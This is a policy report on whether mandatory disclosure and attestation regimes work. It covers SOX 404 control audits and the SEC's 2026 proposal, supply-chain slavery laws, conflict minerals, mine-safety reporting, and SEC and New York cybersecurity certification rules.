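Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because of fraud, so fraud is the hardest test of section 404. Donelson, Ege and McInnis examined 127 fraud cases in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (2017). According to GAO's summary, auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of them (28 per cent). Companies with an adverse report were more likely to have a fraud discovered within three years, and the link was strongest for frauds by top managers.

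In the other 91 cases investors had no such warning. Controls also fail to restrain employees when senior managers override them. In a 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, also cited by GAO, 32 per cent of frauds came mainly from a lack of controls, and another 19 per cent came from someone overriding existing controls. Fraud is also a small part of what the audit is meant to catch. Between 2013 and 2022, it was involved in only about 3 per cent of all restatements and 7 per cent of material ones, and the rest were due to mistakes.

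Some auditors miss weaknesses because they do not do enough work. The PCAOB has inspected audits for two decades and can punish auditors, but in its 2024 inspections it still found that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for the opinion in 39 per cent of the audits it reviewed, down from 46 per cent in 2023. At the four largest firms the rate was 20 per cent. Inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than this. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts or the controls were wrong, only that the auditor had not done enough to know.

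### The penalty for honesty

Two companies could have the same weak control over sales, with one disclosing the weakness and the other reporting that its controls are effective. If both had to correct their revenue a year later, one would expect the second company's executives to be in more trouble, since they also signed a false statement about controls.

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found no evidence that companies faced heavier penalties for failing to report weaknesses in their internal controls. Among companies that restated their accounts, those that had already reported a weakness were more likely to face shareholder class actions and to replace their managers and auditors.

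Their explanation is that an executive who has published a weakness can hardly claim afterwards not to have known about it, while one who said nothing still has that defence. The disclosure that the Act requires therefore becomes evidence against the executive who made it if the accounts turn out to be wrong.

Investors reward companies that fix weak controls. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins, Kinney and LaFond, 2009), which the SEC cites, examined companies that had reported deficiencies and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. Their cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand, fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around that opinion. An executive therefore does best to find a weakness early and fix it. One who can't fix it in time has a reason to keep quiet. The auditor makes the most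 difference in these cases, because it must report a material weakness even if management left it out.

### What companies pay

Auditors do not bill separately for the audit of controls, so nobody knows exactly what it costs. GAO therefore tracked the total audit fees of 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. The median fee rose by $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year a company became subject to the requirement. It had risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies hire the auditor early to prepare, and it rose by another $47,000 the year after.

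Growing companies pay more for their audits anyway, so GAO also ran a regression that controlled for revenue. In it, companies subject to the requirement paid 19 per cent more in audit fees than exempt ones. The sample was random but too small to represent all companies. Other estimates are in the same range or lower. In 2019 the SEC estimated the total cost at $210,000 per company per year, and *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public*, a 2017 study by Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, estimated about $100,000 in fees.

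Audit fees don't include the company's own staff time and software. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million internally on complying with the Act, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Internal costs therefore rise much more slowly than revenue, which is why the smallest companies complain most.

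People disagree about whether the cost is rising. One audit committee member told GAO that between 2012 and 2024, the hours auditors spent testing controls at a company rose from 3,000 to 8,000 and the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million, both much faster than the company grew. The member blamed the PCAOB, whose officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they inspected against it as before. Both could be right if audit firms document more than the standard requires because they fear inspectors.

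### What the money buys

The figures hardest for defenders of the audit to explain come from an SEC analysis covering 2014 to 2016, which GAO reproduces. An average of 2.5 per cent of exempt companies, excluding emerging growth companies, restated their accounts for a material error each year. The rate was 2.7 per cent among the smaller companies that did have the audit. If the audit prevented many errors, the audited companies' rate should be clearly lower.

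The comparison is less damaging than it looks. The exempt group contains more companies with little or no revenue, which restate less because many errors arise in revenue. A company can also restate only after someone finds an error, and fewer people may be looking for errors at a small exempt company. In the table's newer figures, the audited group has a slightly lower restatement rate, at 4.8 per cent against 5.4 per cent. Neither gap is large, and a comparison this crude can't settle the matter either way.

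Emerging growth companies, which are mostly young and exempt from the audit of internal controls, restated their accounts at a rate of 4.0 per cent a year from 2014 to 2016. The rate was 14.7 per cent a year from 2021 to 2023, although an accounting problem at shell companies that raise money to buy other businesses inflated the 2021 figure. In 2023, well after that problem, it was still 7.9 per cent. Youth explains some of this, but it also means that the law exempts companies from the audit at the age when they make the most errors.

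The SEC estimates that less than 6 per cent of exempt companies voluntarily had their internal controls audited in 2024. One would expect a low rate whether or not the audit is worth its price to shareholders. The managers who decide might have to publish a weakness as a result, and they can expect worse treatment for having published it if the accounts later prove wrong. Some of the benefit also goes to investors in general, who trust the market more, rather than to the company that pays for the audit.

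Executives' opinions do little to settle whether section 404's benefits exceeded its costs. The SEC's proposal cites a 2009 study by its staff in which financial executives saw benefits in section 404 but rated its net effect as negative. It also cites a paper, based on a survey from 2008 and 2009, in which corporate insiders rated the benefits of the attestation above its costs, especially once they had some experience with it. However, fewer of them answered that question than the survey's other questions.

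### Is it a ritual?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power made the general case against this kind of checking. He argued that as auditing spread through British public life, auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems of control instead of its work. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit, and the audits reassured the public more than they informed it.

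Krawiec, a law professor, made a sharper accusation in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She argued that internal compliance programmes do little to deter misconduct and may serve mainly as window-dressing, which courts and regulators then accept as grounds for leniency. Among critics of section 404, Cunningham comes closest to Power when he warns of controls "designed for auditability rather than effectiveness". He reports that audit partners must answer inspectors' questions about last year's controls during this year's closing work, which distracts them from the difficult accounting judgments that often lead to restatements.

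Two studies suggest that the section 404 audit was more than a ritual. Feng and colleagues found that inventory management improved after companies repaired weaknesses in their controls. Bedard and Graham found that auditors detected most of the unrepaired deficiencies, which would not be expected if the audit were a formality.

Other findings fit Power's account well. Small companies dropped the audit after 2020 and nobody could detect a difference. Most opinions on companies that later restated their accounts were clean until the restatement became public. At one company, testing hours almost tripled, and the committee member who reported this mentioned no improvement. There is also some support for Krawiec's claim about legal protection, since executives who wrongly reported effective controls fared no worse than those who had been candid, and in some respects better.

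The evidence of real change comes from companies where someone identified a particular weakness and staff then repaired it, while the evidence of ritual comes mainly from routine years, when an auditor confirms again that a control works and the paperwork grows. According to Cunningham, the Act did most to curb earnings manipulation in its first years, and the later evidence is mixed. A competent outsider's first inspection seems to be much more useful than the tenth. That would support auditing controls less often at companies with a good record, or changing what auditors examine, more than abolishing the audit. It is also a reason not to exempt companies that nobody has yet inspected.

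### The SEC's proposal

The SEC's May 2026 proposal would do almost the reverse, by keeping the audit only for companies with a public float of at least $2 billion and 60 months of reporting. The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would lose the requirement, about 60 per cent of those now subject to it. At GAO's median figure of $219,000 each, they would save about $350 million a year in audit fees:

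1,596 × $219,000 ≈ $350 million

The SEC expects larger companies to save more than that, but GAO's figure is for a company's first year, when some of the work is done only once. The SEC's headline estimate of $1.9 billion a year covers the whole proposal, including cuts to other disclosures.

The SEC acknowledges that the change would probably make management's assessments and the accounts less reliable at some companies. It responds mainly that the affected companies are bigger and better established than those exempt today, and that more analysts and large investors follow them. Their controls are also better, as the table shows. But these companies have been through the audit, many of them every year since 2004, and the SEC concedes in a footnote that the audits may be part of the reason.

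Besides management's own assessment, the only remaining check would be the audit of the accounts. The auditor would still have to understand how the controls work and tell the audit committee about any material weakness that came up, but would no longer have to look for one.

Section 404(c), which Congress added in 2010, exempts every company that is neither an "accelerated filer" nor a "large accelerated filer". The SEC defines both terms, so it can widen the exemption without a vote in Congress by redefining one and abolishing the other. Georgiev's doubts about the SEC's authority to do this rest partly on what US courts call a "major question", a matter so important that an agency needs clear permission from Congress.

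The SEC's plan is still a proposal. The 60-day comment period ended in July 2026, and Mondaq's review of the letters describes divided opinions on the $2 billion threshold, the loss of the audit and the five-year wait. The SEC expects to issue final rules in early 2027, but A&O Shearman warns that the next administration might not keep them.

### A newly listed AI developer

The five-year wait would matter most to very large companies going public. Suppose an AI developer whose financial year ends in December lists in March 2027, with $5 billion in revenue and $50 billion of shares held by outside investors. Its revenue is too high for it to count as an emerging growth company.

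| Annual report for the year ending | Current rules | SEC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | No report on controls, because the company is new | The same |
| December 2028 | Management's assessment and auditor's attestation | Management's assessment only |
| December 2029 to December 2031 | Both | Management's assessment only |
| December 2032 | Both | Both, if the float was at least $2 billion in 2031 and 2032 |

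The company would pass 60 months of reporting in March 2032, so the first audit of its controls would cover the end of that year, four years later than under the current rules. The wait would be the same whatever the company's size, even with a float of $500 billion.

Few companies are in this position. *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* (Perry, Walsh and Zepralka, 2026) reports that 20.7 per cent of companies would stay fully covered without the wait and 19.2 per cent with it. The difference is about 90 companies. The SEC seems aware that these cases are awkward, because it asked the public whether "the very largest new registrants" need five years and whether they should face the audit sooner. It says the wait gives new companies time to prepare, but a developer with $5 billion in revenue can afford an auditor.

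An AI developer's untested accounts would include some difficult ones, such as long commitments to buy computing power, income shared with cloud companies, and the number of years over which to depreciate chips that may soon be out of date. Each depends on managers' estimates, the area where the SEC's guidance calls for the most direct testing. For those four years, managers would decide for themselves whether the controls over these estimates had a material weakness, and Rice, Weber and Wu's findings suggest that they would gain little by admitting one.

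The delay would not affect how the company tests its models or decides to release them, because section 404 has never covered those controls.

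## Supply-chain and mine-safety laws that require only information

Lawmakers have also required companies to report on harms that have little to do with their accounts, such as forced labour, armed conflict and mining accidents. California and the US Congress passed three such laws between them in 2010, and the UK added another in 2015. All four require companies to publish information and rely mostly on readers to put pressure on them. None requires a company to show that its safeguards work, although one originally required an outside audit.

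### California: "to what extent, if any"

The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act, which took effect in January 2012, covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide receipts above $100 million a year. Under the California Legislature's *SB-657 Human trafficking* (2010), each must disclose "its efforts to eradicate slavery and human trafficking from its direct supply chain". The company must state on its website "to what extent, if any" it does five things:

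- checks its supply chains for the risk of slavery, noting if no third party did the checking
- audits its suppliers against its own standards, noting if the audits were not independent and unannounced
- requires direct suppliers to certify that their materials comply with the slavery laws of the countries where they operate
- keeps rules and procedures for employees and contractors who fall short of its standards on slavery
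- trains the staff and managers who run the supply chain.

A company that did all five would have something close to a set of internal controls, but the words "if any" allow a company to answer "no" to each. The California Attorney General's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* confirms that a company making no effort must post a statement to that effect under each heading. Even a retailer with $10 billion in sales can therefore comply fully by disclosing that it does none of the five.

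The Legislature expected consumers to use their purchases to force companies to change, and found that they could not do so without disclosures showing which companies were making an effort to address slavery and trafficking. It also described these crimes as "often hidden from view" and difficult to track. Shoppers can learn from a retailer's website that it audits its suppliers, but not whether forced labourers made a particular product.

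The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act doesn't require anyone to check whether companies' disclosures are true. Each year, the state's tax board sends the Attorney General a list of the companies the law covers, based on the line of business they declare on their tax returns. The Act's only remedy is a court order to comply, which the Attorney General can seek. In 2015, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *What Retailers Need to Know About the California Transparency in Supply Chains*, the Attorney General wrote to companies asking them to voluntarily submit information about their disclosures. Some plaintiffs have tried to sue under California's consumer-protection and false-advertising laws instead, since the Act leaves those remedies intact.

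### The UK: a director signs

Section 54 of the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* applies to suppliers of goods or services whose turnover is above a threshold set by the government, and it covers all of a company's supply chains, not only the direct ones. Every year the company must publish either "the steps the organisation has taken" to keep slavery and trafficking out of its business and supply chains, or a statement that it "has taken no such steps".

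The *Modern Slavery Act 2015* lists six topics that the statement "may include", among them policies, areas of risk and staff training. Another is the company's effectiveness in preventing slavery, measured against "such performance indicators as it considers appropriate". A company can therefore leave effectiveness out or choose how to measure it. According to the Act's official notes, section 54 does not prescribe the statement's contents or require any action beyond preparing it.

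Section 54 of the UK Modern Slavery Act requires a company's board to approve its statement and a director to sign it. The director signs only an account of the steps the company took, whereas US executives who certify under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sign for their own evaluation of the controls. Section 54 does not require anyone to test whether a step worked. If a clothing company reports that it sent its code of conduct to all 300 of its suppliers, the director can honestly sign that statement even if no supplier opened the email. A director can also honestly sign a statement that the company took no steps.

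The signature may still have some value because it puts the subject in front of the board once a year, but the board can discuss the subject without anyone visiting a factory.

The Secretary of State can ask the High Court for an injunction against a company that publishes no statement. A company that ignored the injunction could face an unlimited fine, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. In its guidance, the government leaves it to consumers, investors and campaign groups to complain about a poor statement.

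The text of section 54 in force in August 2026 still had the optional list, and the law firm Linklaters described the requirements as relatively light in a guide updated that July. The UK government has meanwhile raised its expectations through its guidance, *Transparency in supply chains*, which asks companies to be open in their statements about cases of abuse they uncover, so that others can learn from them. Such cases would be far more informative than a list of policies. But a company that follows this advice publishes damaging facts that its competitors may leave out. American executives who admitted to weak accounting controls were in a similar position. When the accounts turned out to be wrong, they fared no better than executives who had made no such admission.

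Neither California's Act nor section 54 makes anyone responsible for measuring whether forced labour declined. This could not be determined from the statements alone and would require independent inspections of the suppliers.

### Conflict minerals: a duty to investigate

Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) have long made money from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, for example by taxing miners. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, was an attempt to cut off that income through the companies whose products contain the metals. The SEC wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last in a long series that Congress ordered, sets out what a company must do:

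1. Decide whether any of the four minerals is necessary to a product that it makes or has made.
2. Make a reasonable inquiry, in good faith, into the country the minerals came from.
3. If they may have come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, and not from scrap, investigate their source and chain of custody and file a report on the investigation.

The third step, due diligence, is much more demanding than anything in the California or UK law. The company must follow a recognised framework rather than write its own criteria. Almost all companies use the OECD's, which covers management systems, finding risks, responding to them, independent audits of smelters and refiners, and annual reporting. But the law punishes only a failure to investigate or report. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that discovers its purchases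 supported the conflict faces no sanction and only has to report it.

The SEC's rule also provided for an independent private sector audit. The auditor was to give an opinion on whether the design of the company's investigation conformed to the framework, and on whether the company had carried out the investigation it described. This would have put the rule close to the fourth of the five steps of obligation, with criteria for the design set outside the company. But the auditor would not have had to judge whether the company was right about where its metals came from.

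### How the audit became optional

The rule required companies to identify products that they had not found to be "DRC conflict free". The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to make that statement about their own products violated the First Amendment. The court rejected the challenges to most of the rest of the rule.

SEC staff then issued guidance that companies no longer had to describe their products in any of the rule's categories, and needed an audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". In 2017 the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the due-diligence report. This guidance doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, and staff called it temporary. It was still in place in May 2026, when Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*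 (2026), a law firm's note to clients, described the rules as at a "practical standstill". Companies must still make the country-of-origin inquiry and file a short account of it.

In 2023, 1,017 companies filed conflict minerals disclosures, and seven of them included an audit. Another 114 explained that, under SEC staff guidance, they had not filed one. GAO examined a random sample of 100 filings and found none that called a product "DRC conflict free". Yet 15 per cent of the companies that had investigated their supply chains reported that their minerals had not benefited armed groups. These companies told investors much the same thing without using the phrase that would have triggered an audit. A law that requires an audit only of companies that make a particular claim gives them a good reason to word the claim differently.

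No body like the PCAOB supervised the few audits that companies did commission, either. In 2016 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department plan how to assess whether these audits were accurate. The department agreed but had not done so by February 2023.

### What companies did, and what happened in the Congo

Companies kept investigating their supply chains even after the SEC's staff stopped pressing them to. GAO estimates that 94 per cent of companies that filed in 2023 carried out due diligence. One industry representative attributed the continued reporting to market pressure and the fear of losing business. A customer that files a report needs information from its suppliers, which in turn need it from their own suppliers.

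Some purchasing practices changed as well. About 79 per cent of companies used data from programmes that audit smelters and refiners, which are few enough to make checking them practical. One company reported dropping every smelter that did not meet a programme's standards. The share of companies that could form at least a preliminary view of where their minerals came from rose from 49 per cent in 2015 to 63 per cent in 2023. These figures come from the companies' own filings, but the filings describe specific actions, which most statements under the UK law need not do.

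Of the companies that carried out due diligence in 2023, 62 per cent could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. A manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers, many steps removed from the mine, and it investigates mainly by sending them a questionnaire. Among the companies that surveyed their suppliers, 42 per cent reported that some had not replied. Of all filers, 43 per cent reported incomplete or inaccurate answers.

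Records from the mines are also unreliable. Global Witness, a campaign group, reported in 2022 that the most widely used tagging scheme had let through minerals from mines that inspectors had not approved, including mines occupied by armed groups. A smelter's auditor who checks the tags would find nothing wrong with these minerals.

To measure whether the law achieved its purpose, GAO also compared violence in the Congolese territories that the rule was most likely to affect with violence elsewhere in the country from 2004 to 2022, allowing for mineral prices, rainfall and earlier fighting. It found no evidence of a decrease. Violence spread in the affected territories with small-scale gold mines. In an average one, the chance of a violent event in a given month was 43 to 95 per cent higher than before the law. Gold is easy to smuggle and hard to trace, so armed groups may have had more reason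 to fight over it.

Part of the estimated increase may be due to a mining ban in the DRC. Two months after Congress passed the Act, the country's president banned mining for about six months in three eastern provinces, which GAO counted among the places the US rule affected. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, but GAO's adjustments in response did not materially change its findings. In line with those findings, a 2023 study by Jeffrey Bloem, which GAO cites, estimated that the Act roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016. It also found 42 to 51 per cent fewer workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and Bloem suggests that miners without work had more reason to join armed groups. If he is right, people responded to the law in a way that hurt those it was meant to help.

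Opponents of the rule have used this record to call for its end. In June 2026 two Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, asked President Trump to terminate, revise or waive it, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access* (2026). They put the burden of compliance at $709 million and six million staff hours, and argued that the reports do not reliably show whether minerals finance armed groups. GAO's 62 per cent figure supports the argument about reliability. Their main argument is that the rule helps China gain control of African minerals, and they rely on the president's power to act in the interest of national security. The Act also lets the president end the rule once armed groups no longer benefit from the trade, but that would be hard to claim, because UN experts reported in June 2024 that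 armed groups still controlled the mineral trade in part of North Kivu province.

The SEC's current leadership is unlikely to revive the audit. In May 2026, when the SEC proposed to repeal its climate disclosure rules, its chairman, Paul Atkins, said disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". Sections 1502 and 1503 conflict with that principle because Congress wrote them to influence corporate behaviour, but the SEC cannot repeal an act of Congress.

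### Mine safety: publishing an inspector's findings

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, then added section 1503 to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. Companies that report to the SEC and operate US mines must now list in their annual and quarterly reports the serious safety citations they received, the proposed fines, any related legal action and any deaths. If an inspector issues an imminent danger order, which is more serious than an ordinary citation, the company must file a separate notice within four business days.

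Section 1503 requires a mining company to report facts that the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), a federal agency, already holds, rather than describe the company's own safety policy. MSHA inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and their citations can lead to fines or, in some cases, closure. MSHA had published the results on its website since 2000, usually within a day of the inspection. The new duty therefore gave the public almost no new facts, but it put the existing ones in documents that investors read and executives sign.

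In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) tested whether publishing safety records in a different place could change safety by itself. They compared mines belonging to companies that report to the SEC with mines belonging to other owners, before and after the law required the SEC-reporting companies to repeat their inspection results in financial reports. MSHA inspected both groups of mines and published the results for both.

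An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose both groups received 10 citations per 100 hours of inspection before the law. Afterwards, the other mines received 9 and the SEC-reporting mines 8. The fall from 10 to 9 would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the law is the gap between 9 and 8:

(8 − 9) / 9 ≈ −11 per cent

The study estimated that citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent. Coal miners also produced less per hour, which added labour costs of about 0.9 per cent of revenue. The lower productivity suggests that companies did more than improve their paperwork, which alone would have given them no reason to dig more slowly.

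This method depends on the two groups being alike apart from the law. Citations, injuries and productivity moved in parallel in both groups from 2000 until the middle of 2010. The groups also responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that followed other fatal accidents and applied to every mine, so companies that report to the SEC do not simply react more strongly to disasters. Minor citations, which companies need not report, did not increase, which suggests that inspectors were not downgrading serious citations to minor ones.

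Mine operators also report safety information to MSHA themselves and could leave some injuries out. But section 1503 concentrates on citations, so hiding an ordinary injury would have done little for a company's financial report. Inspectors write the citations, so the fall in citations makes a real improvement more likely. The study provides much weaker evidence about disasters, because the United States had only five major mining disasters between 2000 and 2014, too few to show whether another Upper Big Branch became less likely.

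The researchers suspect that pressure from investors explains the change. When a company filed a notice of an imminent danger order, its share price fell by an average of 0.41 per cent, or about $4 million for a company worth $1 billion. Mutual funds, especially those that advertise socially responsible investing, also sold shares in the quarter of the filing. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the university where most of the researchers worked, fund ownership fell more than twice as much when an order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on MSHA's website. The researchers call such filings "the billboards of the financial community". These results show that investors reacted to the filings, but not that their reaction led managers to make mines safer. Some managers may have acted because they could no longer plausibly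 deny knowing about the hazards.

### Why publication was enough for mines

The mine-safety law had three advantages that the other laws lacked, in whole or in part.

| | Mine safety | Conflict minerals | California and UK supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that readers can count | Citations and deaths at a company's own mines | Violence, but nobody can link it to one buyer | Few, because forced labour is hidden |
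| Who produces the facts | Government inspectors | Suppliers, through questionnaires | The company itself |
| Readers who react | Investors sold shares | Customers demanded answers from suppliers | The laws rely on consumers, investors and campaigners |

Investors can use countable outcomes to compare one company with another, or with itself a year earlier, but they can't do this with written statements about a commitment to ethical sourcing. The incident reports that AI developers must make under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could also be counted, although developers write those reports themselves.

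The inspector matters most because a company can't edit an inspector's findings. A mining company that wants fewer citations has little choice but to remove the hazards, but a company under the California or UK law can improve its statement by rewriting it. A manufacturer worried about conflict minerals can protect its reputation by buying metal from another continent, which may leave Congolese miners without work. Companies are likely to choose the cheapest way to make their reports look better, and this was what lawmakers wanted only in the case of the mines.

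Reactions from readers were not enough by themselves to make disclosures reliable. Customers pressed their suppliers about conflict minerals, and companies kept investigating for years without any threat of enforcement, but most still had no reliable facts to pass on.

Section 1503 worked without attestation, but it did have independent checking. MSHA's inspectors went underground several times a year and looked at the work itself, which most auditors of a company's procedures would not do. The conflict-minerals audit would have been a poor substitute for these inspections even if the SEC had enforced it. An auditor could have confirmed that a company sent out its questionnaires and followed the OECD's steps, but in most cases the company would still not have known where its tin came from.

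## Cybersecurity rules: a description for investors, a signed certification for New York

Weak passwords, like forced labour, are hidden from outsiders such as investors, so cybersecurity rules also depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. In the US, the SEC requires public companies to describe how they manage the risk of a break-in to their computer systems. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which licenses banks, insurers and mortgage lenders, instead prescribes safeguards and requires two senior people to sign a yearly statement about whether the company has them.

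### "Processes, if any"

The SEC's rule took effect in September 2023. It added Item 106 to Regulation S-K, the list of what companies must disclose in their annual reports and other filings. Under eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, the online text of the rule, a company must "describe the registrant's processes, if any, for assessing, identifying, and managing material risks" from cyber threats. It should mention, where they apply, any outside assessors or auditors it uses and any process for overseeing risks from its suppliers. It must also describe how the board oversees cyber risks and which managers are responsible for them.

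A company could write that its security chief has twenty years' experience, reports to the audit committee every quarter and hires consultants to test the network by attacking it. It would not have to publish their findings. The words "if any" allow a company to have no processes, as they do in California's supply-chain law, although few large companies would want to tell investors they have none.

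One sentence in the filing concerns results, where the company must describe whether cyber risks "have materially affected or are reasonably likely to materially affect" it. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2024) surveyed the filings of companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies, and found that the most common answer, given by 40 per cent, largely repeated the rule's own words. Investors learn almost nothing from that answer, though a company that has had no serious incident may have nothing more to add. The survey covers only large companies, and this finding does not show how specific the rest of the text is.

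The SEC said the rule was meant to inform investors better, so it did not promise to change how companies protect themselves. A separate part of the 2023 rules requires companies to report a material incident within four business days. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the whole annual report under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but nobody has to certify that the cyber defences work. Item 106 was still in force with this wording in June 2026.

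### New York: certify or admit

New York's regulation, known as Part 500, has applied since 2017, and NYDFS amended it heavily in November 2023. Among other things, it requires companies to limit who can see customer data, delete data they no longer need, and report incidents within 72 hours. One of its most important requirements is multi-factor authentication, which means that users need something besides a password to sign in, such as a code sent to a phone. According to ComplianceForge, a company that sells compliance documents, this has been mandatory for all access since 1 November 2025.

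By 15 April each year, a company must file either a certification that it "materially complied" with Part 500 during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgement that it "did not materially comply". The acknowledgement must identify every section the company failed to meet and describe the nature and extent of the failure, according to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* It must also give a timetable for fixing the failure or confirm that it has been fixed. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign the filing.

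Before the amendment, a company that found any non-compliance during the year, however minor, could not certify. Few companies run a large network for a year without a lapse, so a strict reading would have left many unable to sign. The word "materially" solved that problem but made the certificate less informative. Data Protection Report (2023), a law-firm blog, quotes the regulator as intending to let companies certify if they materially complied, and JD Supra notes that a company may be able to certify even if it has violated the regulation. Part 500 has no counterpart to financial auditors' definition of a material weakness, so signers have to judge for themselves how serious a lapse must be to prevent certification.

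They must be able to defend the judgement. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, a guide for insurance agents, tells them to keep the supporting documents for five years. A false statement to the regulator is itself a violation, and the person who signs it could be personally liable, according to Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification*. The second signature can be a formality in a small agency, because someone who runs both the business and its cybersecurity signs in both spaces.

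### One gap, two filings

A hypothetical mortgage lender with 5,000 employees is listed on a US stock exchange and licensed in New York. In March 2026 it buys a smaller lender, whose 400 staff can open their email from any browser with only a password. Their mailboxes contain loan applications with Social Security numbers. The security team notices the gap in October and closes it on 30 November. Nobody finds any sign of an intruder.

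In its annual report, the lender writes that it has a cybersecurity programme, that outside consultants test it, and that no cyber risk has materially affected the company. All of this can be true, and the lender has no duty to mention the email accounts unless the gap is reasonably likely to affect it materially. It would be in trouble only if it had made a more specific claim, such as "All our staff use multi-factor authentication", which would have been false for eight months. A careful lawyer would therefore remove that claim from the report.

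The New York filing covers all of 2026, so the gap still counts even though the company closed it in November. In an acknowledgement, the company would name section 500.12, which covers multi-factor authentication, state that 400 people could open their email with only a password from March to November, and confirm the repair. It could instead certify on the grounds that those 400 people are only 8 per cent of the staff, but that would be risky given what their mailboxes held. NYDFS fined Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, $2 million in August 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe, NYDFS alleged, among other things, that Healthplex had moved its email to a new system without requiring multi-factor authentication for web access.

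| | SEC annual report | New York filing |
|---|---|---|
| Must the gap appear? | Only if it is reasonably likely to affect the company materially | Yes, unless the signers judge that the company still materially complied |
| What difference does the repair make? | The company has less reason to mention the gap | The company confirms the repair instead of giving a timetable |
| Who signs? | The chief executive and chief financial officer, for the report as a whole | The highest-ranking executive and the security chief, for this subject alone |
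| Who receives it? | Investors and the public | The regulator |

New York's filing is much more likely to make the lender deal with the gap, partly because the signers must work through a list of requirements they didn't write. But customers and investors would learn nothing from the filing.

### Penalties for false certificates

NYDFS has treated false certificates as violations in their own right. The law firm Alston & Bird identifies the order against National Securities, a broker, as the first to do so, and JD Supra describes the failures behind it. Orrick's *NYDFS, insurance company reach $1.8 million cyber breach settlement* (2021) covers the insurers First Unum and Paul Revere, National Law Review covers an insurance agency, and FindKnowDo's *Insurance Provider Settles NYDFS Charges for Cybersecurity Violations* covers the largest of the four penalties.

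| Company | Penalty | Failures found | False certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Securities | $3 million | Multi-factor authentication incomplete, two incidents not properly reported | 2018 |
| First Unum and Paul Revere | $1.8 million | Multi-factor authentication missing | 2018 |
| An insurance agency | $1.9 million | Multi-factor authentication rules broken, audit trails not kept for three years | 2020, with none filed for 2018 or 2019 |
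| An insurance provider | $4.5 million | Too much access to email, no policy for disposing of old consumer data | Every year while the failures lasted |

Companies that kept quiet about weak controls seem to have faced no heavier penalties under section 404, but in New York a company faces an additional charge if an executive wrongly signs the certification.

It is impossible to tell how much of each penalty was for the signature, because each order also covers the failures themselves, and the regulator fines companies heavily for those. In April 2026 two Delta Dental companies agreed to pay $2.25 million after hackers exploited a flaw in a file-transfer tool. According to Mondaq's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement*, the regulator objected to the companies' data disposal, incident plans and late notification. In November, Rocket Mortgage and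 Nationstar Mortgage agreed to pay $6.75 million over allegations that they reported incidents late and failed to protect customers' data (Appel, 2026, *Rocket Mortgage pays $6.75M to NYDFS over alleged cybersecurity lapses*). Like the invented lender's case, this one involved an acquired business; *Rocket Mortgage Fined $6.7M By NYDFS Over Cyber Lapses* (Jarvis, 2026) describes a theft of customer information at a company that Rocket had bought.

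### SolarWinds: accounting controls stop at the accounts

The SEC once tried to use an accounting law to punish SolarWinds, a Texas software company, for weak cybersecurity. Businesses and government agencies use the company's Orion software to manage their networks. In 2020 attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malicious code in an Orion update, exposing up to 18,000 customers.

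In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. It was the SEC's first case against a security chief over cybersecurity. The SEC alleged that the company had misled investors about its defences. It also relied on the 1977 law on accounting controls, which requires controls that allow access to assets only with management's authorisation. The SEC argued that the network and source code were among the company's most valuable assets, so a failure to keep hackers out was a failure of accounting controls.

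No federal court had evaluated this theory, according to Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024). But it had already led to a settlement in June 2024, when R.R. Donnelley, a marketing and printing company that had been hacked, paid $2.125 million.

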